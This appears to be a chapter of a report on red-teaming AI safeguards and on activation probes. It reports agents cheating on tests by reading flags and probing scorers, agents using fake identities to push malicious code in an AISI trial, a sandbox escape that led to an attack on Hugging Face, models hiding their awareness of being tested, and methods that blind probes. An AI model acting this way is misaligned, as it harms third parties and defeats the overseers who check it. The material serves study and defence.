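SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a full cycle of testing, updating and retesting. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026. It tested several versions, including one with the classifiers switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests in a set about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. The new version without classifiers refused every request in the set. SecureBio sent its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model.

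The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests even before the fix, so the classifiers would probably have protected the public without it. But SecureBio had found that one of the two layers of protection was almost missing. The retest is weaker evidence than that finding, because it shows only that OpenAI fixed the cases SecureBio had reported. Showing that the fix extends to similar cases would require new requests.

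SecureBio also tested a version with no safeguards to measure how much the model could help someone who had got past every defence. This matters because a weak safeguard is not much of a problem if the model is harmless without it.

### People, bounties and automated attackers

Testers can hire experts, offer rewards to the public or let a program generate the attacks.

| Source of attempts | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
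|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Salaries, even if the team finds nothing | Deep, but limited to threats the team understands | Low, since people learn and change their approach |
| Paid bug bounty | Prizes for successful attacks, plus staff to check reports | Many people and ideas, concentrated on whatever earns a prize | Low, since each contest attracts different people |
| Automated attacker | Development first, then computing time | Very many attempts, but only of kinds the program can produce | High, since the same program can attack every new version |

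Bounties can buy many attempts for little money. In 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past its classifiers in an eight-level contest. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. The prizes came to about 18 cents per interaction, not counting Anthropic's staff time or the unpaid hours of participants who won nothing.

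The prizes also influenced what kind of jailbreak participants looked for. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant who passed every level with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first who did it with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on any question. One team used a universal jailbreak, a second came close, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

Anthropic's standing programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, also focuses on universal jailbreaks. Accepted participants get free access to a model and can report these jailbreaks at any time. Universal jailbreaks deserve the attention because a single one can expose every dangerous topic. But an attacker with one question needs only a narrow jailbreak, and a bounty for universal ones gives people little reason to look for narrow ones. A month with few reports is also hard to interpret, because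 the defences may be strong or the best attackers may have been busy elsewhere.

Automated attackers avoid that last problem because a developer can run them at any time. They are particularly useful for models that change every few months, since the results of last year's bounty show little about this year's classifier.

### Anthropic's automated attacker

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its completed and retired safety targets, gives the deadline as January 1, 2027. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It wanted the system because future attackers may be more sophisticated than the people a bounty attracts, and it hoped to stay ahead of even large state-sponsored teams.

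Anthropic met the goal on October 6, 2026. It compared the automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparison used eight questions from the bounties and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

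This is an impressive result on a narrow task. The original goal included both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only biological ones. There were only eight questions, and the 24 pairs are not independent evidence because the same questions recur against successive classifiers from one company. Anthropic also chose the test, ran it and judged the outcome. In its announcement, it did not explain how it scored submissions, how many attempts the system made, what the computing cost, or whether the system had learned from earlier bounty reports. It plans to publish a longer account.

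The comparison was with bounty hunters, so it does not show how the system would fare against a state-sponsored team. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its current goals, Anthropic concedes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

The test's speed may matter more than its score, because the developer may have replaced the classifier by the time a bounty of several months ends. The developer can run a two-day test on each new classifier before customers depend on it. But an outsider who built a similar system could find attacks just as quickly, and the result suggests that stronger attacks existed than the ones bounty participants had submitted.

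### What an attack success rate can support

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The observed rate is zero, but the true chance of success, *p*, may be higher. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

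(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

A 1% chance per try sounds small, but an attacker can try again. The probability of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which grows quickly:

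| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A test of 300 attempts without a failure therefore does not rule out that someone who tries 100 times has a better than even chance of success. In practice, the provider may notice 100 suspicious requests and close the account. The formula does not account for that defence, and a test that counts only the model's answers does not measure it.

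Both calculations assume independent attempts, which are rare. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one attempt than to 300, so the true upper bound is higher than 1%. Attackers' attempts are not independent either. If a 1% average success rate means that attacks always work on one question in a hundred and never on the other 99, someone who needs an answer to one of the 99 will fail however many times they try. But anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every question.

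A public contest in November 2026 shows how unrealistic the assumption of independent attempts can be. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company's public test record, lists 5.7 million messages from 4,508 participants, who attacked 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a participant who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about one in four, ever succeeded. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each.

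The 2.8% is an average across all participants. Some probably sent a few messages and gave up, and others must have been far more skilled than the rest. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse needs to know what the most skilled attackers can do, which the average doesn't show.

### Why rates from different teams rarely agree

Two tests from the same week in July 2026 seem to contradict each other. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got biological-weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%, and found no model fully resistant. Two days later, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably.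 Of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

The two tests measured different things, and Gray Swan's measures are different again:

| Source | Threat | Unit of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin, on Cisco's test | Getting biological-weapons information | Success within five turns | Up to 88% |
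| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Cost of a reliable jailbreak | Two models under $300, two held |
| Gray Swan, biological benchmark | Help with biological weapons | Success within one attempt | 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon |
| Gray Swan, November contest | The contest's own challenges | Breaks per message | 0.3% to 11.4%, depending on the model |

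The number of attempts accounts for part of the difference. A 2.9% chance per attempt becomes about 14% over five independent attempts. That is still far below 88%, so the choice of models, the strength of the attacks or the definition of success must account for the rest. A judge who counts any forbidden fact as a success will report far more successes than one who requires useful instructions. The definition of an attempt also varies. Gray Swan's contest counts each message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in one break has a rate of 10%, whereas a team that counts conversations would record 100%.

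Judges also make mistakes, which matter most when real successes are rare. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successes. Then

reported rate = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures. The reported rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.9%, which is almost three times the true rate, and most of the reported successes are errors. A low reported rate therefore means little unless the testers have also measured the judge's error rate, for instance by having experts grade a sample of the same answers.

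Some judges are easy to fool because they check only the final answer. In a common cybersecurity test, an agent passes by submitting a "flag", a hidden piece of text that it should be able to obtain only by solving the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and had each run audited. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Agents searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the testing system's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but agents solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating.

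Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found it in 0.3% of logs and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The NIST figure is a share of all logs, not just successful ones, so it would be lower even if the auditors had agreed on every case. The 3.4% and 37.1% figures are both shares of successful runs, and the second is still about eleven times the first. The models and auditing methods differed, so missed cheating doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any unaudited pass rate.

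Telling the agents not to cheat only partly worked. With the strictest instructions, Kouremetis' measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with an anti-cheating instruction than without one. Agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure, which a judge checking for web searches would miss.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses a different measure. It counts as cheating any attempt to reach the goal through an out-of-scope or prohibited action, even if the attempt fails. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found cheating in 12.6% of test runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit that they had cheated, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for a record of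 what it did.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

Rates are most comparable when one team runs the same tests on every model. Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026 to do this continuously. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and had published reports on 78 models by early December. The company's researchers write the benchmarks and test new models as they are released. They keep the test items private to keep them out of training data.

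The tracker also draws on public contests. Gray Swan has held 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes, and it uses the successful attacks as material for its tests. This combines two of the methods in the first table, with people inventing new attacks and the benchmark applying attacks to each model in the same way. It also reduces a common weakness of fixed tests, which get easier to pass as developers learn to block the attacks they contain.

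One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The scores vary enormously:

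| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table should not decide a purchase. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is nearly as wide as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the best Gemini 4 model. But the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

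The ranking also depends on the threat. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 94.3% with a limit of 15 attempts. If that is the chance that at least one of the 15 succeeds, each independent attempt would need a success rate of only 17%. Comparing the 94.3% with Gray Swan's single-attempt scores for weapons misuse would therefore be misleading.

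The tracker is partly independent of developers. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and releases the data for free. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Because the test items are private, outsiders can download the scores but cannot rerun the tests to check them.

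### Keeping a test contained

Capable agents must be contained during testing because an agent that fails a test may already have done something, whereas a chatbot only produces text that the tester can delete. Several organisations discovered in 2026 that their containment was inadequate.

AISI had the best-documented case. In July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure what the models could do. Both were common practice.

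In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

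The agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them and did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that separates them from AISI's other systems. The institute had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision soon enough. General security monitoring raised the alarm, because AISI had no system for watching the test itself as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. This cannot be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

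Trials can also lose their independence when one run influences another, as happened in this incident. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, but because the runs were not all independent, that 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere.

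Containment has failed in other ways. Anthropic found that in four cybersecurity tests, all from the same outside partner, it had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan and found no other cases as serious. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

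A facility for testing agents therefore needs to account for human error and deliberate escape as well as risks the testers knowingly accepted. In its follow-up to the July incident, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### When a model recognises the test

A test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. This matters less for classifiers, which treat identical requests from a tester and a criminal the same way. It matters a great deal when testing what an agent does on its own initiative, because a model that detects a test may follow the rules more carefully than usual, or less carefully if it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

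The second possibility came up in the investigation of AISI's incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in a simulation and studied the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, but less often.

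This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model had identified it as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the original incident involved real people.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Better training should also improve behaviour in ordinary use, whereas an improvement caused by test awareness might disappear outside the laboratory.

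AISI met the same problem in a different test, which measured whether models would continue an act of sabotage already under way against safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. The institute advises caution with these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. If Opus 4.7 recognised the test every time, repeating it would not show how the model behaves in real use. The 300-trial calculation gives an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves in the test, and that limit applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both.

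Testers can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, found them in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the fall could mean less awareness or just less visible awareness. Forkast concludes that the newer model has learned to hide its awareness, because it reasons about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor at the same level of reasoning effort. This is some evidence for Forkast's view, but a model can think about how its work will be graded without suspecting a safety test, so Apollo's more cautious reading is better.

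Making tests more realistic should help, but realism conflicts with containment. AISI left internet access on partly to match a real attacker's conditions. A sealed simulation is safer but gives the model more signs that its environment is simulated.

### What routine use requires

Developers can already attack chatbots regularly and fix the weaknesses they find. For others to rely on the results, testers need shared definitions of the threats. Two teams that agree on the attacker's skill, the harmful outcome and the permitted number of tries can compare their attack success rates, even if they use different attacks. FAR.AI has made a start by proposing a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that developers already run in production. This makes the standard practical to adopt, although those defences may be too weak to stop future attackers.

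Judges need testing too. A team could publish its judge's two error rates along with each attack success rate, and several teams could grade the same set of answers to measure how much they disagree. For agents, a judge has to examine the whole record of a run, since Kouremetis' results show how much an automatic check of the final answer can miss. This takes more work than checking a flag, and the work grows with the length of the task.

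The main gap in testing agents is the lack of safe facilities. After its incident, AISI began building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and it now requires a reason for any internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test, and adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. A large institute can afford this work, but a small research team probably needs to borrow someone else's facility.

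Testers also need legal protection, because their work looks like an attack. They ask for dangerous material and try to get around safeguards, which a provider's terms of use may forbid, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. A safe harbour is a written promise that the developer will not punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. These rules matter because they limit what testers may do. For example, Anthropic's programme on HackerOne excludes denial-of-service attacks, tricking people into giving information, and taking over other people's accounts.

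Anthropic offers bounties and has a public disclosure policy with a form for reporting security flaws, but researchers also need to know whether they could face legal action for their testing. A safe harbour, in which a company promises not to take such action, would protect them only in part, because a company can waive only its own claims. The promise would not bind prosecutors or a third party whose computers the test had affected, so full protection would also require legislation.

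Even with legal immunity, outside testers would still depend on developers. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that testers who want access to the next model have a reason to go easy on the current one, and that written independence rules cannot remove this pressure. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

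Safeguards can also hinder legitimate security work. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it tried to use leading American models for the analysis, but their safety restrictions got in the way. According to Axios, it instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, but an investigator would need such an exemption before an attack, because there would be no time to apply during one.

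## Interpretability: reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability means working out what a model computes internally. Adversarial testing evaluates a model by what it writes and does, so it can give misleading results if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. Interpretability tools instead analyse activations, the numbers a neural network produces at its inner layers while processing an input.

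Probes are much closer to routine use than tools that try to explain a model's reasoning. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property chosen in advance. Google already uses probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The explanatory tools are less mature, and most of their users are researchers.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it represents the token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A probe takes the list from one layer, *x*, and multiplies each number by a weight of its own. It adds up the results and a constant *b*, then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

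score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a tiny model's activations are three numbers, *x* = (2, −1, 3), and the probe has weights *w* = (0.5, −0.4, 0.6) and *b* = −1.2. The total is 1.0 + 0.4 + 1.8 − 1.2 = 2.0, and σ(2.0) is about 0.88. If the threshold is 0.8, this token sets off an alarm.

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Experts, or another model, label a set of example prompts as harmful or harmless.
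2. Engineers run the prompts through the model and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle.
3. A training program adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The model itself does not change.
4. Engineers use a separate set of examples to choose a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms.
5. In live service, software computes the score while the model processes each request. If the score passes the threshold, the provider can block the answer, order a further check or record the event.

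Probes add little computation because the model has already computed *x*. If the activations are 8,000 numbers long, the probe above needs 8,000 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions. By contrast, having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service.

A probe works on only one model because other models arrange their activations differently. Developers therefore have to retrain and retest their probes for every new release.

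### Why an alarm needs a second check

Harmful requests are rare, so most of a probe's alarms are false, as with the classifiers that look for AI training jobs. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. A provider that blocked every flagged request would mostly block innocent customers.

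A high score is also weaker evidence of harm than it appears. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.88 means odds of about 7 to 1 that a similar training example was harmful. In live traffic, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so the same score means odds of about 7 to 9,999, or a probability of less than one in a thousand.

The usual remedy is to have a language model read whatever the probe flags. Suppose the language model confirms 95% of the harmful requests it reads and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. About 86 correct alarms and 20 false ones remain, so about four in five are correct. The language model, which takes more compute than the probe, has read about 1,090 requests instead of a million.

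The second check cannot recover the ten harmful requests that the probe missed. Engineers can reduce the number of misses by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe then caught 99 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the language model would have to check about 10,000 requests, still only 1% of the traffic.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The most detailed public account of probes in a commercial product is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026). It describes probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because legitimate security work looks very similar. A student asking how a famous data breach happened uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning one.

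The team compared its probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the text of the same prompts. The table shows five of the classifiers. The simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and the selected probe is the design the team chose for further experiments.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
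|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| Simple probe | 6.2% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |

The selected probe's weighted error came close to that of the two best language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, the weighting reflects Google's priorities. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. Those weights make sense for a service with a huge number of ordinary users, but under them a probe can miss two in five disguised attacks and still score well.

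#### What broke when the inputs changed

Long prompts caused the worst failure. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts because long ones take more compute to process, then tested them on attacks buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The simple probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

Averaging explains this. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request each get a total of +6 before the conversion to a score, and 900,000 tokens of code each get −2. The request alone averages +6, an obvious alarm, but the request and code together average −1.999, almost the same as the code by itself.

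Using the highest token value instead of the average solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high value by chance, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One design that used maximum values missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

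The selected probe computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. This reduces the effect of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out. Another way to fix the problem was to train directly on long prompts. This gave a slightly lower weighted error, 2.4%, but raised the training cost 22-fold, partly because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory.

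The team also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best result matched the selected probe. AlphaEvolve also showed a risk of automated research when the team used it to generate disguised attacks. The scoring program counted a missing reply as a success, so some early versions produced prompts so long that they crashed the server.

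Better designs helped much less against attacks that unfold over several messages or hide inside a story. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the disguised attacks in the table, and a determined human could presumably write better ones. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

#### What Google deployed

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, which combines a probe with a language model. The cascade uses the probe's result when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the prompts in between to the language model. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Most of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

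Google has since put cyber-misuse probes, designed partly from the study's findings, into public versions of Gemini. A probe in a working commercial product is at level 9 on NASA's scale. Its accuracy deserves a lower rating, because the published error rates come from test sets and show that the probes miss many disguised attacks. The probes in the study also monitor only what users send, so they can't detect harm that first appears in the model's answer.

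### Running probes on live traffic

Google has engineers who can build probes into its own systems. Most other organisations run models with open-source serving software, such as the widely used vLLM, where research tools for reading activations do not work. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) explains why and offers a free software library for reading activations in such software.

The main difficulty is batching. Serving software saves money by processing many customers' requests in the same step, and the mix changes from one step to the next. Suppose the model is partway through answering customers A and C when customer B sends a six-token prompt. In one step the software processes one token for A, the first four for B and one for C. The activations form a table with six rows, and row 6 belongs to C. By the next step A's answer is complete, so the table has only three rows, two for the rest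 of B's prompt and one for C.

A probe that kept treating row 6 as C's would have nothing to read, and in a busier system it would score another customer's text. The provider might then cut off the wrong customer. Undercurrent avoids this by using the scheduler's records to work out which row belongs to which request and token at every step.

Stopping a request also takes time. vLLM finishes a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model usually produces at least one more token after a probe raises an alarm. If the software waits for the probe's result before continuing, every customer in the batch waits too. Undercurrent can avoid this delay by running the probe in the background, but the probe then can't stop the request. An operator also has to decide whether to stop a request when a probe takes too long. Letting it continue risks missing an attack, while stopping it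 interrupts the customer's work because of a software fault.

Errors are hardest to notice when they produce plausible numbers. For one common family of models, vLLM splits a layer's result into two parts and adds them later. Software that copies only the first part gives the probe the wrong activations, but the probe still returns a score. Undercurrent adds the parts itself and reports an error if it does not recognise the format.

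The library is still at an early stage. It relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it supports only one minor version at a time. By default, it also does not run when a model is spread across several worker processes, which is how operators normally run the largest models. A small company could use it with a modest model today, but would have to recheck it whenever vLLM changed.

### Borderline requests and the harmful moment

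Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI built a probe for the company's model Beam. Their paper, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), lists three obstacles to wider use of probes: accuracy, localisation (finding the point where harm occurs) and the burden on the serving system.

Accuracy is difficult because some actions can be either legitimate or criminal. Under the company's policy, writing a security patch is always harmless and stealing passwords is always harmful. But whether scanning a network for weaknesses is harmful depends on whose network it is and why the user wants to know, and the words of the request may not show either.

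Localisation matters because a conversation can contain a harmful request followed by a good refusal. A single label for the whole conversation would train the probe to treat the refusal as harmful too. Alfano and colleagues therefore had a language model divide conversations into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk separately. The probe also keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score for a token can depend on earlier messages.

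Alfano and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged no more than 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor that used the large language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. This result is unusual because probes, which cost less to run than language models, are usually less accurate.

Part of the advantage probably comes from the training data. The probe learned from more than a million chunks labelled under the company's own policy, and the test used the same labelling method. The labelling model left a chunk unlabelled if its answers to the policy questions could lead to different verdicts. This kept doubtful labels out of the training data, but the 93.1% therefore excludes the most ambiguous chunks, where a provider most needs help.

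The 5% false-positive rate would mean 50,000 false alarms per million conversations on ordinary traffic. The real rate should be much lower because most conversations have nothing to do with security, but a provider would have to measure it before using the probe to block anyone.

The probe adds very little delay. It has about 350,000 weights, while Beam uses 23 billion for each token. With 64 simultaneous users, monitoring every token reduced the system's output by 0.6%. However, the probe ran on a separate, additional GPU, and the 0.6% doesn't include that GPU's cost.

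Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan had made on Beam. With the probe, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, when a user watching the text appear might already have read most of it. Because the attacks were recorded, the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

### What a probe cannot explain

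Probes can also monitor a model's conduct. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect reward hacking (cheating to get a high score on a task) as it happens. If the probes work as well elsewhere, they would save much of the labour of auditing agents' records.

A probe can show that a model's activations differ when it cheats, but not that the model knows it is cheating. The difference might reflect something that usually accompanies cheating, such as a task that is too hard, in which case the link may disappear when the task changes. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a 2021 case in which researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern did not hold on a different dataset.

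Attackers can break the link deliberately. Henry, who builds probes himself, also cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. Those attackers had access to the probe or influence over the model's training, and ordinary customers have neither. A provider should still keep its probes secret, but this makes them harder for outsiders to check.

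Even a reliable probe detects only what somebody thought to look for, and its score doesn't show why the model behaved as it did. Investigators who want to know why a model attacked a real company, or regulators who want to know what else it might do, need tools that explain more.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. Models represent far more concepts than they have numbers, so each number takes part in representing many unrelated ones, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the concepts again. It takes an activation *x* and expresses it as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary of features, then uses those features to rebuild the activation:

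*f* = ReLU(*W₁x* + *b₁*)

*x̂* = *W₂f* + *b₂*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *f* lists how active each feature is, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. In a standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σ|*fᵢ*|

The squared distance penalises a poor copy, and the sum penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between the two penalties.

Researchers feed in activations from a large amount of unlabeled text and get a dictionary that may have millions of features. They then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example, "legal language" or "errors in code". The name is an interpretation by a person or another model, so it needs checking.

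One check is to strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the feature's name. Another is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text. This second test gave poor results in 2024. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer usually left a model performing as if it had received less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its training computation. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, broadly agreed but thought it was hard to convert the drop in performance into computation reliably. On either view, the autoencoder left out much of what the model used.

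Even a poor copy of a model's internal activity might be useful, so Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tried using them for practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall that they expected a classifier built on interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

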